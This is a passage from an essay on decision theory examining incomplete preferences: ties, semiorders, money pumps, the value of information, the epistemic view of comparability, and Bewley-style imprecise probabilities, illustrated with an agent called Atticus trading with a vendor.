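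Allowing for gaps also does away with most of the curve. Suppose someone has ten apples and ten oranges, isn't sure how to weigh them, and welcomes a change only if it is an improvement at two different rates. At the first rate an apple is worth one orange, and at the second it is worth three. This person won't give up an apple for two oranges, or two oranges for an apple. For a change of a apples and b oranges to leave the person exactly as well off as before, it must be worth nothing at both rates:

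a + b = 0 and 3a + b = 0.

Only a = b = 0 satisfies both equations, so the original bundle ties only with itself. With more kinds of goods, a few ties can remain, but Mandler shows that they make up a negligible fraction of the boundary of the set of bundles at least as good as the original.

This result assumes that goods come in any quantity and that the agent always wants more of them. Ties are common when an agent cares about only a few things. A chess player who cares only about winning is indifferent among all the moves that force a win, and a shopper is indifferent between two identical tins of soup. Mandler's argument is a good reason to doubt that a tie explains why someone can't choose between two careers, but it doesn't show that ties are rare among all the choices agents face.

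### Atticus with a tie

Suppose that Atticus really is indifferent between A and B. Each has a utility of 10, and every dollar adds 1 whichever one Atticus holds. In the vendor's first trade, Atticus gives up A for B plus $1, which raises its utility from 10 to 11. In the second, it gives up B for A plus another $1, which raises its utility to 12. Atticus accepts both trades and gains $2 without having to look ahead or sign any contracts.

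The tie between A and B guarantees only the first of these trades. The second also requires a dollar to be worth the same alongside either option, so that A plus $1 ties with B plus $1. If B were a seat next to a vending machine and A were not, Atticus might prefer to stop at B plus $1, which would still be a gain.

When a vendor offers an even swap, A for B with no money involved, Atticus's utility function gives it no reason to accept or refuse. Atticus can always keep what it has, always swap, or toss a coin. No such rule can cause a loss, because an even swap doesn't change its utility. If the vendor charges a fee, swapping would leave Atticus worse off, so it refuses.

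The rule for breaking ties can still matter to a myopic agent. An agent that keeps what it has whenever options tie will miss the dollar that the pizza vendor offers for swapping pepperoni for mushroom and back. An agent with foresight sees that holding mushroom will lead to pepperoni plus a dollar, so it isn't indifferent to the first swap.

All three coherence guarantees therefore hold for an agent whose missing preferences are ties. It never accepts a trade that lowers its utility unless it foresees a larger gain, so it never takes a sure loss. With foresight, it picks the plan with the highest-utility result, so it never follows a dominated plan. One utility function fits all its choices, and that function is an expected-utility function if the agent's preferences over lotteries meet the other axioms.

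An agent that swapped tied options back and forth all day would look odd, so *Why Not Subagents?* gives it a small "bid/ask spread". The term comes from dealers, who buy at a slightly lower price than they sell at. An agent with a spread needs a small incentive to trade, so it refuses an even swap in either direction. The essay treats this as equivalent, for practical purposes, to swapping freely in both directions.

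It is equivalent as long as the spread is smaller than the gain from any trade the agent might be offered. With finitely many options, there is always a spread small enough. But an agent with a spread of five cents that considers offers one at a time would turn down a thousand offers worth four cents each, forgoing $40 in total. A spread that large makes the agent ignore real differences in value as well as exact ties.

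### Differences too small to notice

Agents can also fail to rank options when the difference between them is too small to detect. Luce (1956) points out in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* that the usual theory treats indifference as transitive, which requires an agent to tell apart any two levels of utility. Jamison and Lau (1973) similarly object in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* that the economic theory of individual choice assumes that people have virtually perfect discrimination.

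Luce's example, which Suzuki quotes, is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person is offered 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before it, so the last contains five. The person can't taste the difference between adjacent cups, and so doesn't prefer either. If "no strict preference" were transitive, the person would also have no preference between the first cup and the last.

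Psychologists call the smallest change a person can detect a just noticeable difference. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* cites Weber's law, from 1834, which makes this difference proportional to the amount already present. If the coffee drinker could detect a change of 10%, they could just distinguish the eleventh cup from the first. Near the sweet end, they would need a step of about fifty cups to notice a difference. About seventeen barely noticeable steps would separate one cube from five. Luce's theory allows for this by letting the size of a noticeable difference depend on the level of utility.

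Luce called the resulting preferences a semiorder. In the version by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes that Suzuki uses, a strict preference is a semiorder if it satisfies three conditions for any options W, X, Y and Z:

1. No option ranks above itself.
2. If W ranks above X and Y ranks above Z, then W ranks above Z or Y ranks above X.
3. If W ranks above X and X ranks above Y, then W ranks above Z or Z ranks above Y.

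Scott and Suppes proved that, on a finite set, these conditions hold exactly when there is a utility function u and a fixed positive threshold δ such that

X ranks above Y if and only if u(X) > u(Y) + δ.

John and David's joint preferences fit this description. One set of utilities that works is 0 for cheese, 2 for mushroom, 2.75 for anchovy, 3.5 for pepperoni and 5 for sausage, with a threshold of 1. Pepperoni beats mushroom by 1.5, which is noticeable, but anchovy is only 0.75 away from each of them. All the other differences are above 1. A single person with these utilities and this threshold would accept and refuse exactly the same swaps as John and David do together. No utility function that treats the missing preferences as ties can reproduce these choices.

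### Free swaps that add up to a loss

Consider an agent with three options, High, Middle and Low, with values 2, 1 and 0. It doesn't notice differences smaller than its threshold of 1.5, so the only difference it notices is between High and Low. Suppose it starts with High and agrees to any swap that doesn't make it noticeably worse off. A vendor offers Middle for High, then Low for Middle, and the agent agrees both times. It now has Low, which it ranks below the High it could have kept by refusing both swaps, and this is already a sure loss.

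The vendor can make money out of this by offering High back for a payment worth 0.2. High less the payment is worth 1.8, which is more than 1.5 above Low, so the agent pays. It is back where it started but 0.2 poorer. Compared directly with its starting point, this loss is too small to notice, and the agent would go round again. Only after eight laps, when it has paid 1.6, would it notice that it was worse off than at the beginning. (If it registers money only as part of an option's total value, the vendor needn't bother with the laps. The agent would hand over 0.2 for nothing.)

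The classic money pump covers only cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) emphasizes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. There is no such cycle here, because the agent's only strict preference is for High over Low. Gustafsson's coffee drinker, who preferred less sugar whenever two cups tasted the same, did have a cycle. Luce's drinker has no preference between cups that taste the same, so the vendor needs the drinker to agree to swaps that bring no noticeable benefit.

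The status quo rule prevents such swaps, so the agent starts with High and keeps it. If the agent trades only for something noticeably better, each trade raises the value of what it holds by more than 1.5. The first guarantee therefore holds, because no series of trades can leave the agent with something worse than it started with.

The second doesn't. Suppose the agent starts with Low, and the vendor offers to swap Low for Middle and then Middle for High, both for free. Neither swap is a noticeable improvement, so an agent that judges one offer at a time stays with Low, although it ranks High above Low. Foresight doesn't help if the agent will apply the status quo rule again at the second step. It predicts that it would refuse to swap Middle for High, so its first choice is between Low and Middle, which it can't tell apart. To get High, it would have to adopt the whole plan and stick to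 it, like Atticus.

The third guarantee also fails, at least if utility must depend only on the options. The agent won't trade Low for Middle or Middle for High, so Low's utility would have to be at least as high as Middle's, and Middle's at least as high as High's. Yet the agent will pay 0.2 to trade Low for High. Its single choices do fit maximizing value minus a penalty of 1.5 per trade, and someone who found trading that tiresome would make the same choices. But for that person, staying with Low in the two-step example would be sensible, because two trades would bring a total penalty of 3 and a gain of only 2.

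Under a more permissive rule, the agent accepts swaps between options it can't tell apart but refuses anything noticeably worse than an option it remembers holding. It will trade High for Middle and then refuse Low. It will also trade Low for Middle and then Middle for High if the vendor offers those swaps. Small losses can still add up, but they never leave the agent more than 1.5 below the best option it has held, a difference it can't notice by definition. The first guarantee still holds by the agent's own ranking, but not by its underlying values.

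### Lotteries and unnoticed losses

Uncertainty can defeat the status quo rule. Mongin describes how Gustafsson extended the money pump in 2010 to preferences without a strict cycle, by replacing the options with lotteries and applying a dominance principle. Three tickets on the roll of a die show how such a pump can work on our agent:

| Roll | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | High | Middle | Low |
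| 3 or 4 | Middle | Low | High |
| 5 or 6 | Low | High | Middle |

Suppose the agent prefers one ticket to another if it is noticeably better on some rolls and noticeably worse on none. Moving from ticket 1 to ticket 2 replaces High with Middle on a 1 or 2, and Middle with Low on a 3 or 4. The agent notices neither loss, but it does notice the gain on a 5 or 6, where High replaces Low. So it prefers ticket 2 to ticket 1. For the same reason, it prefers ticket 3 to ticket 2, and ticket 1 to ticket 3.

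That is a cycle of strict preferences, and the agent will pay a small fee at every step, even if it follows the status quo rule. This happens because it ignores each loss of 1 but counts each gain of 2 in full, although the two losses together cancel the gain. An agent that applied its threshold to each ticket's expected value would find that all three are worth 1 and keep the ticket it had. So the status quo rule prevents sure losses only if the agent compares gambles as wholes.

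### Filling in the order by indirect comparison

The agent can also get around the threshold by comparing each of two options it can't tell apart with a third. High ranks above Low, but Middle doesn't, which is evidence that High is better than Middle. High ranks above Low but not above Middle, so Middle must be better than Low. The agent has now recovered its full ranking. In the same way, a coffee drinker who can tell the first cup from the twelfth, but not the second from the twelfth, can work out that the first has less sugar than the second.

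With a semiorder, such indirect evidence never conflicts. If u(X) is at least as high as u(Y), then X ranks above everything that Y ranks above, and anything that ranks above X also ranks above Y. If no third option separates X from Y, they satisfy Mandler's definition of indifference, and the agent can treat them as tied. It then has a complete order and can trade according to that order instead of its immediate impressions. This restores all three guarantees for choices among these options, with the same need for foresight as before, but the agent must make and remember many comparisons.

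Atticus can't do this, because its indirect evidence conflicts. A plus $1 ranks above A but not above B, which suggests that B is better than A. B plus $1 ranks above B but not above A, which suggests the reverse. Since A plus $1 ranks above A and B plus $1 ranks above B, the second condition on semiorders requires that either A plus $1 rank above B or B plus $1 rank above A. Neither does, so no single utility function with a threshold can produce Atticus's preferences, even if the threshold varies with the level of utility.

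The same test applies to Raz's two careers. If a person doesn't prefer a slightly improved legal career to the musical one, that rules out an exact tie, but a threshold could still explain it if the person's sense of how good each career is were coarse enough. To rule out the threshold as well, we would also noticeably improve the musical career, perhaps with better concert halls. If the person notices both improvements but still doesn't prefer either improved career to the original version of the other, neither a tie nor a single threshold can explain the lack of preference.

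People surely notice differences more easily between similar options than between dissimilar ones. Anyone can see that a pizza with a dollar on top is better than the same pizza without it, but the dollar doesn't make pepperoni any easier to compare with mushroom. If an agent works the same way, the size of a difference in utility doesn't determine whether the agent notices it, so one utility function with one threshold isn't enough to predict its trades.

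## Uncertainty about which option is better

An agent that follows expected-utility theory has no gaps in its preferences, however little it knows about which option is better. People who can't choose between two careers often explain that they don't know which would suit them, and the theory deals with exactly this kind of uncertainty.

Suppose A is certain to be worth 10 to an agent, while B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. One of them is better, but the agent doesn't know which. B's expected utility is ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10, the same as A's, so the agent is indifferent between them. If someone adds a dollar worth 1 to either option, the agent prefers that option. As long as the agent has a probability and a utility for every possible outcome, it can compare any two options this way, and it will either prefer one or be indifferent.

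An agent can even prefer an option it thinks is probably worse. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, describe someone who is sure that Y is at most slightly better than X but thinks that X may be much better than Y. For example, if there is a 60% chance that Y is better by 1 and a 40% chance that X is better by 10, X's expected utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, so this person should choose X.

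Uncertainty about one's own tastes works in much the same way. An agent that has never tried mushrooms can treat "I like mushrooms" as one more fact it isn't sure of, but it needs a common unit to compare the utilities it would have in each case. Suppose it is equally likely to be a pepperoni lover, with utilities of 10 for pepperoni and 0 for mushroom, or a mushroom lover, with those numbers swapped. Both pizzas have an expected utility of 5. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so we could double the mushroom lover's numbers without changing what a mushroom lover prefers. Mushroom would then have an expected utility of 10, and pepperoni would still have 5. The agent therefore has to decide how much a mushroom lover's enjoyment counts against a pepperoni lover's, perhaps by asking what each would pay. If it can't, it may have a gap, but the gap comes from lacking a common unit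 rather than from not knowing its tastes.

### The value of finding out

Although the agent ties A and B, it cares about learning what B is worth. If it finds out before choosing, it will take B when B is worth 20 and A when B is worth 0, for an average of ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15. Choosing without this information gives it an average of 10, so it will give up to 5 units of utility to find out. An agent that is certain B is worth 10 also ties A and B, and the same sweetening would decide its choice, but it would give up nothing to learn more about B.

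Less reliable information is worth less. Suppose a reviewer judges B correctly 80% of the time. After a good review, B's expected utility is 16, so the agent takes B. After a bad one, it is 4, so the agent takes A. The agent's expected utility with the review averages 13, so the review is worth 3. If A were worth 17, the agent would take A even after a good review, and the review would be worth nothing.

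The statistician I. J. Good published a general result about this in 1967. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits both Good and Leonard Savage with showing that free information never has a negative expected value. Suppose a question has possible answers e₁ to eₙ. An agent that chooses without asking gets the expected utility of its best option:

V(choose now) = max EU(X).

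An agent that asks first can pick the best option for each answer:

V(ask first) = p(e₁) max EU(X | e₁) + … + p(eₙ) max EU(X | eₙ).

Here EU(X | e₁) is X's expected utility once the agent has learned e₁. Good's theorem is that V(ask first) is at least as high as V(choose now). The agent could ask and then ignore the answer, which has the same expected utility as choosing now, and picking the best option after each answer can't be worse than that. Asking first is strictly better unless one option is best whatever the answer.

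The theorem needs several assumptions:

1. Asking is free.
2. The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization, which means that its new probabilities will be its old probabilities given the answer.
3. It is certain that it will then choose an option with the highest expected utility.
4. Given the facts, an option is worth the same whether or not the agent has asked.

Skyrms illustrates how the second and third can fail with two agents who should not want the information. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who interprets the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option.

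The fourth assumption is easier to overlook. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader chooses between a crime novel and a biography, and prefers the novel for its suspense. Reading a plot summary first would spoil the novel, because the reader's enjoyment depends on not knowing in advance who the villain is, whoever it turns out to be. The reader therefore reasonably declines the summary, even though it is free.

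This assumption also needs careful wording, as Pruss (2026) shows with a coin that has already landed. You win a dollar if you bet correctly on heads or tails. If you bet on heads without looking, your bet is worth 50 cents. If you look first and then bet on heads, it is worth almost a dollar, because you will almost certainly have seen heads. So looking changes the expected value of a bet on heads, given that you make it. The assumption has to be that looking doesn't change the value of that bet given that the coin shows heads.

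Graves extends the theorem to agents whose evidence is uncertain, such as a glimpse of the coin in bad light. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that the theorem may still be false as general advice. They recommend making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way to do that. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also doesn't carry over to agents who have imprecise beliefs rather than definite probabilities.

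### Atticus and an uncertain B

Suppose Atticus is this agent, holding A, and each dollar is worth 1. The vendor first offers B plus $1 for A, then offers A plus $2 for B plus $1. If Atticus learns nothing between the two trades, it accepts both and gains $2, just as it did when A and B were exactly tied.

Atticus does better still if it can find out what B is worth while holding B. If B turns out to be worth 20, Atticus keeps both B and the dollar, for a total of 21. If B is worth 0, Atticus makes the second trade and ends up with 12. The average is 16.5. Finding out before the first trade would be no better, because Atticus would make that trade either way.

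Under other conditions, the same agent can look as though it has a gap. Suppose the vendor allows only one swap, either today with $1 added or tomorrow with nothing added, and Atticus will learn B's value overnight. Whether it holds A or B, swapping today gives it the other one plus $1, worth 11, while waiting is worth 15, so it refuses. An indifferent agent isn't supposed to refuse a sweetened swap in both directions. But Atticus's options today include waiting, and it ranks them all. If the vendor added $6 instead of $1, Atticus would swap at once.

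All three coherence guarantees hold for an agent that has definite probabilities and plans ahead, for the same reasons as with exact ties, but with expected utility in place of utility. However, the guarantees are relative to what the agent believes. If B is in fact worthless and the vendor withdraws the second offer, Atticus ends up with 1 instead of 10, even though the gamble was reasonable given what Atticus knew.

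An agent can also lose money by changing its mind. Atticus might read a good review of B, pay 1 to swap A for it, discover that the reviewer is the vendor's cousin, and pay another 1 to swap back, ending up with A and 2 poorer. The vendor couldn't have counted on this without knowing something that Atticus didn't. If Atticus had expected to discover a reason to distrust the review, it would have trusted the review less to begin with. An agent that updates by conditionalization can't expect its probabilities to move in any particular direction, so it can't foresee paying to swap A for B and back again.

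A vendor who knows more than Atticus about B's value can exploit that knowledge, so Atticus should treat the vendor's offers as evidence. Suppose the vendor offers B plus $1 only when B is worthless, and A plus $1 only when B is worth 20. Atticus should then refuse whichever offer the vendor makes. An observer unaware of the vendor's inside information might again suspect a gap in Atticus's preferences.

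### The epistemic view of hard comparisons

Some philosophers hold that every apparent gap comes from ignorance or something like it. On this epistemic view, either one career is better than the other or they are exactly equally good, even when nobody can tell which. Donald Regan defended such a view in 1997 for G. E. Moore's sense of "good". In *The case for comparability* (2022), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend a related claim for every comparative expression in ordinary language. They argue that if two things can each have some degree of a quality, then at least one of them has at least as much of it as the other.

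Part of their evidence is how people reason. Anyone told that "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" would infer that Kyle's is better. If some papers were unranked, this inference would be invalid, because Taylor's paper might not be as good as Kyle's even though Kyle's isn't better.

Another argument against gaps in value concerns the line between good careers and the rest. If a good career is always better than one that isn't good, two careers can be unranked only when they fall on the same side of that line. The same applies to the lines that separate very good careers, and the very best ones, from the rest. Speakers can draw such lines almost anywhere, so unranked pairs would have to fit into narrower and narrower bands between them. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to this set of arguments and maintain that gaps in value are possible.

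Dorr and colleagues argue that there are no gaps, so they need to explain why there seem to be so many. They attribute the appearance mainly to vagueness. On their view, when people deny that either of two comedians is funnier, they mean that neither is definitely funnier, much as someone might call a man with thinning hair neither bald nor not bald. Vagueness is a kind of ignorance only on some theories, and Dorr and colleagues' case doesn't depend on which theory is right.

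Chang objects that being torn between two careers feels different from puzzling over a borderline case of baldness. We can settle the borderline case arbitrarily, but the choice of career poses a real question that an arbitrary decision wouldn't answer. Dorr and colleagues respond with a series of careers that runs from one that is plainly not good to one that plainly is, in which each career is hard to compare with the next. For each neighboring pair, someone inclined to judge that neither career is better would also deny that the later one is good and the earlier one isn't. But if all these denials were true, the last career in the series wouldn't be good either. At least one denial must be false, although nobody can say which, as is typical of vague words. Yet the denials feel no different from the judgments that neither career is better.

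This weakens Chang's objection by showing that a strong inclination to say "neither is better" isn't enough to establish a gap. It doesn't show that vagueness explains every hard comparison. *The small improvement argument* (2008) similarly concludes that we can't use the argument from slightly improved options to distinguish real incomparability from indeterminacy due to vague words.

### Does ignorance survive a small improvement?

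The case of the lawyer and the clarinettist is a good test of the epistemic view. Suppose the legal career is better or worse than the musical one by some unknown amount up to 100. A raise worth 1 improves the legal career, but the difference could still be anything from 99 in favor of music to 101 in favor of law, so the person still doesn't know which career is better. Ignorance therefore explains why a small raise doesn't settle the question. It also means that the person isn't justified in asserting the argument's first premise, that neither career is better.

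This explanation is less plausible when even a large improvement doesn't settle which option is better. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers versions of the argument in which the improvement is huge. In the example, a raise worth more than 100 would make the legal career certainly better. If no raise of any plausible size would settle the matter, the person would have to know very little about how the two careers compare.

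Dorr and colleagues also think the argument proves too much. The head of a hiring committee may call two candidates' CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that teaching one more class would have made either CV better than the other. They suggest that people use "equally good" loosely and pay attention to finer differences only when someone mentions one. The premise that neither career is better may be true in the loose sense, while the premise that a small raise makes a career better may be true only in the strict sense.

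The argument is harder for the epistemic view to answer when it concerns the person's preferences rather than which career is in fact better. A person might think the difference in value could be anything from 100 in favor of law to 100 in favor of music, with every difference equally likely. The expected difference is then zero. A raise worth 1 in the law career makes the expected difference 1 in favor of law, so an expected-utility agent would choose law. If the person still has no preference, ignorance about the careers can't be the whole explanation.

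In their 2021 paper, Dorr and colleagues respond that the person has a preference but doesn't know what it is. They argue that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more, and that "like more" follows the same logic as other comparatives. They note that the usual way to express the preference in Irish translates literally as "is better with me tea than coffee". If they are right, everyone's preferences are complete, including those of irrational people, and seem to have gaps because we assume that we can always tell what we prefer.

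People can be wrong or unsure about their own preferences, but a preference that an agent can't detect may not guide its trades. Suppose someone keeps a legal career when offered music with a raise, and keeps a musical career when offered law with a raise, with nothing further to learn about either. They may like one career slightly more without knowing it, but their refusals still don't rank the two, and a vendor would have to deal with those refusals. Dorr and colleagues allow that philosophers may define technical relations that are incomplete. The relation that matters for questions about exploitation and missed gains is the one that governs an agent's trades.

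### Gaps that inquiry can remove

If Ashraf couldn't rank his two rescues because he didn't know how many lives were at stake, Sen would call the gap in his ranking tentative. Sen would call it assertive if Ashraf knew everything relevant about both rescues and still maintained that neither was at least as good as the other.

An expected-utility agent has no tentative gaps, because it ranks options on its best guess. An agent has such gaps only if it waits until it is sure before ranking options. Suppose it ranks one option above another only if the first is better in every possibility it hasn't ruled out. Then it doesn't rank A against B, which could be worth 0 or 20, or against B plus $1, which could be worth 1 or 21.

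If this agent follows the status quo rule, it refuses both of the vendor's trades, although A plus $2 is certainly better than A. It behaves exactly like a committee with one member who believes B is worth 0 and another who believes it is worth 20. Its caution about acting on a guess costs it the $2, since an agent that had the same information but was willing to average the two values would have taken both trades.

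As this cautious agent rules out possibilities, it gains rankings and never loses any. An option that was better in every remaining possibility is still better when fewer remain. Abul Naga and Papi (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, study learning of this general kind, without assuming anything about probabilities. They set ties aside by letting one option stand for all those tied with it, as a conductor who considers all the cellists equally good might pick one to compare with the violinists. Their axioms are:

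1. At every stage, the agent's preferences are transitive and contain no ties between different options.
2. At the start, it ranks no pair of options.
3. It never gives up or reverses a ranking.
4. As long as any pairs are unranked, each stage reduces their number by exactly one.

Abul Naga and Papi prove that the sequences their axioms permit are exactly the ways of getting from no rankings to a complete order by adding one pair at a time. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so learning takes that many steps. Four options take six steps, which can lead to any of 24 complete orders.

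Because each stage can add only one pair, the agent is restricted in what it can learn next. Suppose it has learned only that pepperoni is better than cheese. If it then learned that cheese is better than mushroom, transitivity would also put pepperoni above mushroom, so the stage would add two pairs. The agent must first learn either that pepperoni is better than mushroom or that mushroom is better than cheese. Real learners aren't restricted in this way, and Abul Naga and Papi discuss a looser fourth axiom under which a stage may add several rankings or none.

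The model's fourth axiom assumes that inquiry always completes an agent's preferences, so the model doesn't prove it. An agent with an assertive gap violates that axiom. Under the looser version, learning may stop with some pairs of options still unranked.

The third axiom also rules out much ordinary learning. An expected-utility agent prefers B plus $1 to A today, and will prefer A tomorrow if it learns that B is worthless. It reverses its ranking because the first one was a guess. Abul Naga and Papi consider a weaker axiom that lets an agent reverse its ranking of a pair as long as it still ranks the pair. But the expected-utility agent's preferences are complete from the start, so learning can change them but can't add rankings that were missing.

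### Gaps in what an observer knows

Some gaps are in an observer's knowledge of the agent's preferences, not in the preferences themselves. An analyst who has asked someone only a few questions will be unable to rank many pairs of options on that person's behalf, even if the person could rank them immediately.

Cailloux and Destercke describe "robust" methods for advising decision makers that keep track of uncertainty about their preferences. The analyst starts with a set of possible models of the person's preferences and discards those that conflict with the person's answers. One option is "necessarily" preferred to another if every remaining model ranks it at least as high. If some remaining models rank the first option higher and others rank the second higher, the analyst leaves the pair unranked.

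In their example, each option has scores on three criteria. The person has said only that (0, 0, 2) is better than (0, 4, 0). The analyst assumes that changing a score two options share doesn't affect how they compare. It follows that (3, 0, 2) is better than (3, 4, 0), since only the shared first score has changed. But the analyst can't infer how (1, 1, 1) compares with (0, 2, 2), though asking the person one more question might settle it.

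The necessary preferences are like those of a committee in which each remaining model has a veto. An analyst who traded for the client and made only the trades that every model approved could miss the vendor's $2, even though the client's own preferences were complete. The committee represents the analyst's uncertainty, and it loses members as the client answers more questions.

An observer can draw the wrong conclusion by confusing gaps in their knowledge of a person's preferences with gaps in the preferences themselves. Cailloux and Destercke consider an observer who knows that a person ranks neither b nor c above a. If the person has a complete strict ranking, a must rank above both b and c. If the person's preferences may have gaps, a might be unranked against either.

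A similar problem arises when people say they can't decide. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 60 had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases. Another group of 62 could also ask for a coin flip, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers.

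If a request for a coin flip meant that the patients were tied, counting it as half a vote for each patient should have reproduced the results of the group that had to choose. In that group, the more popular patient in each case received an average of 83% of the votes. Counting coin flips as half votes gave 77%, and leaving them out gave 89%. Both differences from 83% were statistically significant.

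McElfresh and colleagues assume that each person has an underlying utility function, and they model indecision as a separate response. People might ask for a coin flip because the patients seem nearly equal, because neither choice seems acceptable, or because each patient has a stronger claim in some respect. Their survey is good evidence that indecision doesn't always mean a tie. It can't show that undecided people have a complete underlying ranking, because they built that assumption into their models.

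## Beliefs too indefinite to rank the options

An agent can average over what it doesn't know only if it has a probability for each possibility, and sometimes the evidence doesn't seem to supply one. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No statistics show how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and 54% seems no better supported than 18% or 91%. Many philosophers conclude that a reasonable person would have a range of probabilities, perhaps from 10% to 80%. More computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin.

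A range of this kind can produce real gaps in a ranking. Suppose again that A is worth 10 to Atticus and that B is worth either 20 or nothing. This time, Atticus's evidence only narrows the chance that B is worth 20 to a range from 0.3 to 0.7, so B's expected value is anywhere from 6 to 14. An agent that thought 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely to be the right figure would average them, value B at 10, and rank it equal to A, but Atticus has no weights for averaging the figures.

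### Bewley's unanimity rule

Bewley represents such beliefs by a set Π of probability functions. The agent prefers x to y if and only if

E_π(x) > E_π(y) for every π in Π,

where E_π(x) is the expected utility of x according to the function π. Bewley derived this formula from axioms much like those of expected-utility theory, including transitivity and independence, but without completeness. If the set contains a single function, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If it contains several, gaps appear where they disagree. They all give a fair coin a one-half chance of landing heads, so the agent has no gaps between gambles with known odds.

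For Atticus, B plus $1 is worth from 7 to 15, and A's value of 10 still falls inside that range. A plus $1 is worth 11, which falls inside B's range of 6 to 14. A dollar therefore leaves the gap open whichever option it sweetens. Adding more than $4 closes it. B is then worth more than 10 even at the lowest probability, and A, if it gets the money instead, is worth more than 14. (Exactly $4 isn't enough, because the formula requires a strict improvement on every function.)

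The range also determines prices. Atticus would buy B for anything under 6 and sell it for anything over 14, but would do neither at prices in between. Bewley thought this might explain why people who disagree rarely bet against each other. If one person puts the chance of rain between 20% and 50%, and another puts it between 40% and 70%, no odds will make both prefer to bet. This conclusion depends on what people start with, however. Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, consider farmers who have the same land and the same beliefs but prepare differently for drought. When neither choice is better on every function, one farmer may irrigate while another doesn't, and both can then gain by betting on the weather.

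### A committee that disagrees only about the facts

The set works formally like a committee, since every function in it can block a trade. Two members are enough to represent Atticus. B's expected value rises steadily with its probability of being worth 20, so a trade that is an improvement at both ends of the range is an improvement everywhere in between.

| Chance that B is worth 20 | A | B | B + $1 | A + $2 |
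|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 12 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls such a set a "credal committee". It traces the idea to the philosopher James Joyce, who credited it to Elga, a critic of such beliefs.

The members of this committee are estimates with no desires of their own. Both rows of the table use the same utilities and differ only in their estimate of a fact. Two business partners with these opinions could bet against each other on B, and one of them would end up richer, but the same bet made within Atticus would leave Atticus's total wealth unchanged. There is also no one a vendor could pay privately to drop the pessimistic estimate.

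*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indefinite beliefs from indefinite tastes. An agent with indefinite beliefs has many probability functions and one utility function, while an agent with indefinite tastes has one probability function and many utility functions. Atticus, whose two members valued A and B in opposite ways, is an example of indefinite tastes. Given independence and continuity, an agent's preferences satisfy a partial form of completeness exactly when they fit at least one of these two models. *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (Riella, 2015) also covers agents whose beliefs and tastes are both indefinite.

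An agent with indefinite beliefs and an agent with indefinite tastes may both refuse to trade A for B plus $1, or B for A plus $1, but they can differ on other offers. The agent with indefinite beliefs ranks all gambles with known odds, while the agent with indefinite tastes may not. The agent with indefinite tastes can rank bets that pay the same prize, such as "$10 if it rains" and "$10 if B is worth 20", because every utility function that favors more money also favors the likelier way of winning $10. The agent with indefinite beliefs may be unable to rank these bets.

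Evidence can also help an agent whose beliefs are too indefinite to rank its options. The reviewer judges B correctly 80% of the time. After a good review, the chance that B is worth 20 is between about 63% and 90%, so B is worth at least 12.6 and Atticus prefers it. After a bad review, the chance is between about 10% and 37%, so B is worth at most 7.4 and Atticus prefers A. Atticus can rank the options after either review, but a review wouldn't help an agent that already knew all about A and B and couldn't weigh one against the other.

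Evidence can't help an agent that starts from total ignorance, though. If the chance that B is worth 20 could be anything from 0 to 1, it still could be after any number of such reviews, because the set contains functions that put the chance so close to 0 or 1 that no fallible review moves it far. The statistician Peter Walley regarded this as a consequence of claiming to know nothing, and noted that an agent whose starting range is slightly narrower can learn.

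### Plans and the status quo

The vendor's two offers would again turn A into B plus $1 and then into A plus $2. If Atticus applies the status quo rule to each offer separately, it refuses the first trade, because at a probability of 0.3 that trade would give up 10 for 7. It therefore misses out on the $2, as the committee did.

In Bewley's own theory, Atticus gets the money if it knows that both offers are coming. Bewley's main version of the inertia assumption applies to plans. The agent chooses a plan that no other plan beats on every function, and later abandons it only for a plan that beats it on every function. Chambers and Melkonyan combine this with the requirement that the agent move only to something better than its starting point. Atticus's possible plans end with A, B plus $1, or A plus $2. A plus $2 beats A on every function, and B plus $1 doesn't, so Atticus must choose the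 plan that ends with A plus $2. Holding B plus $1 after the first trade gives Atticus no reason to stop, because the status quo is now the plan to make the second trade.

Nobody can plan for everything, and Bewley gives an example in which ignoring a remote possibility leads to a dominated plan. A person will later earn either 3 or 5, thinks the chance of earning only 3 is between one sixth and one third, and borrows 2 to spend now. An insurer the person hadn't planned for then offers to pay 2 if the person earns 3, for every 1 the person pays if they earn 5. The person refuses because the insurance isn't worth buying if the chance of earning 3 is one sixth. But at every probability in that range, it would have been better to borrow slightly more and plan to buy insurance if it was offered. This is true however unlikely the insurer was to appear, as long as the chance wasn't zero.

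### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent would never have a range of probabilities. The argument uses two bets on tomorrow's weather. The dry bet wins $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. The rain bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone whose probability of rain runs from 10% to 80% hears about both bets in advance, then is offered the dry bet and, immediately afterwards, the rain bet. This person cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather between the two offers.

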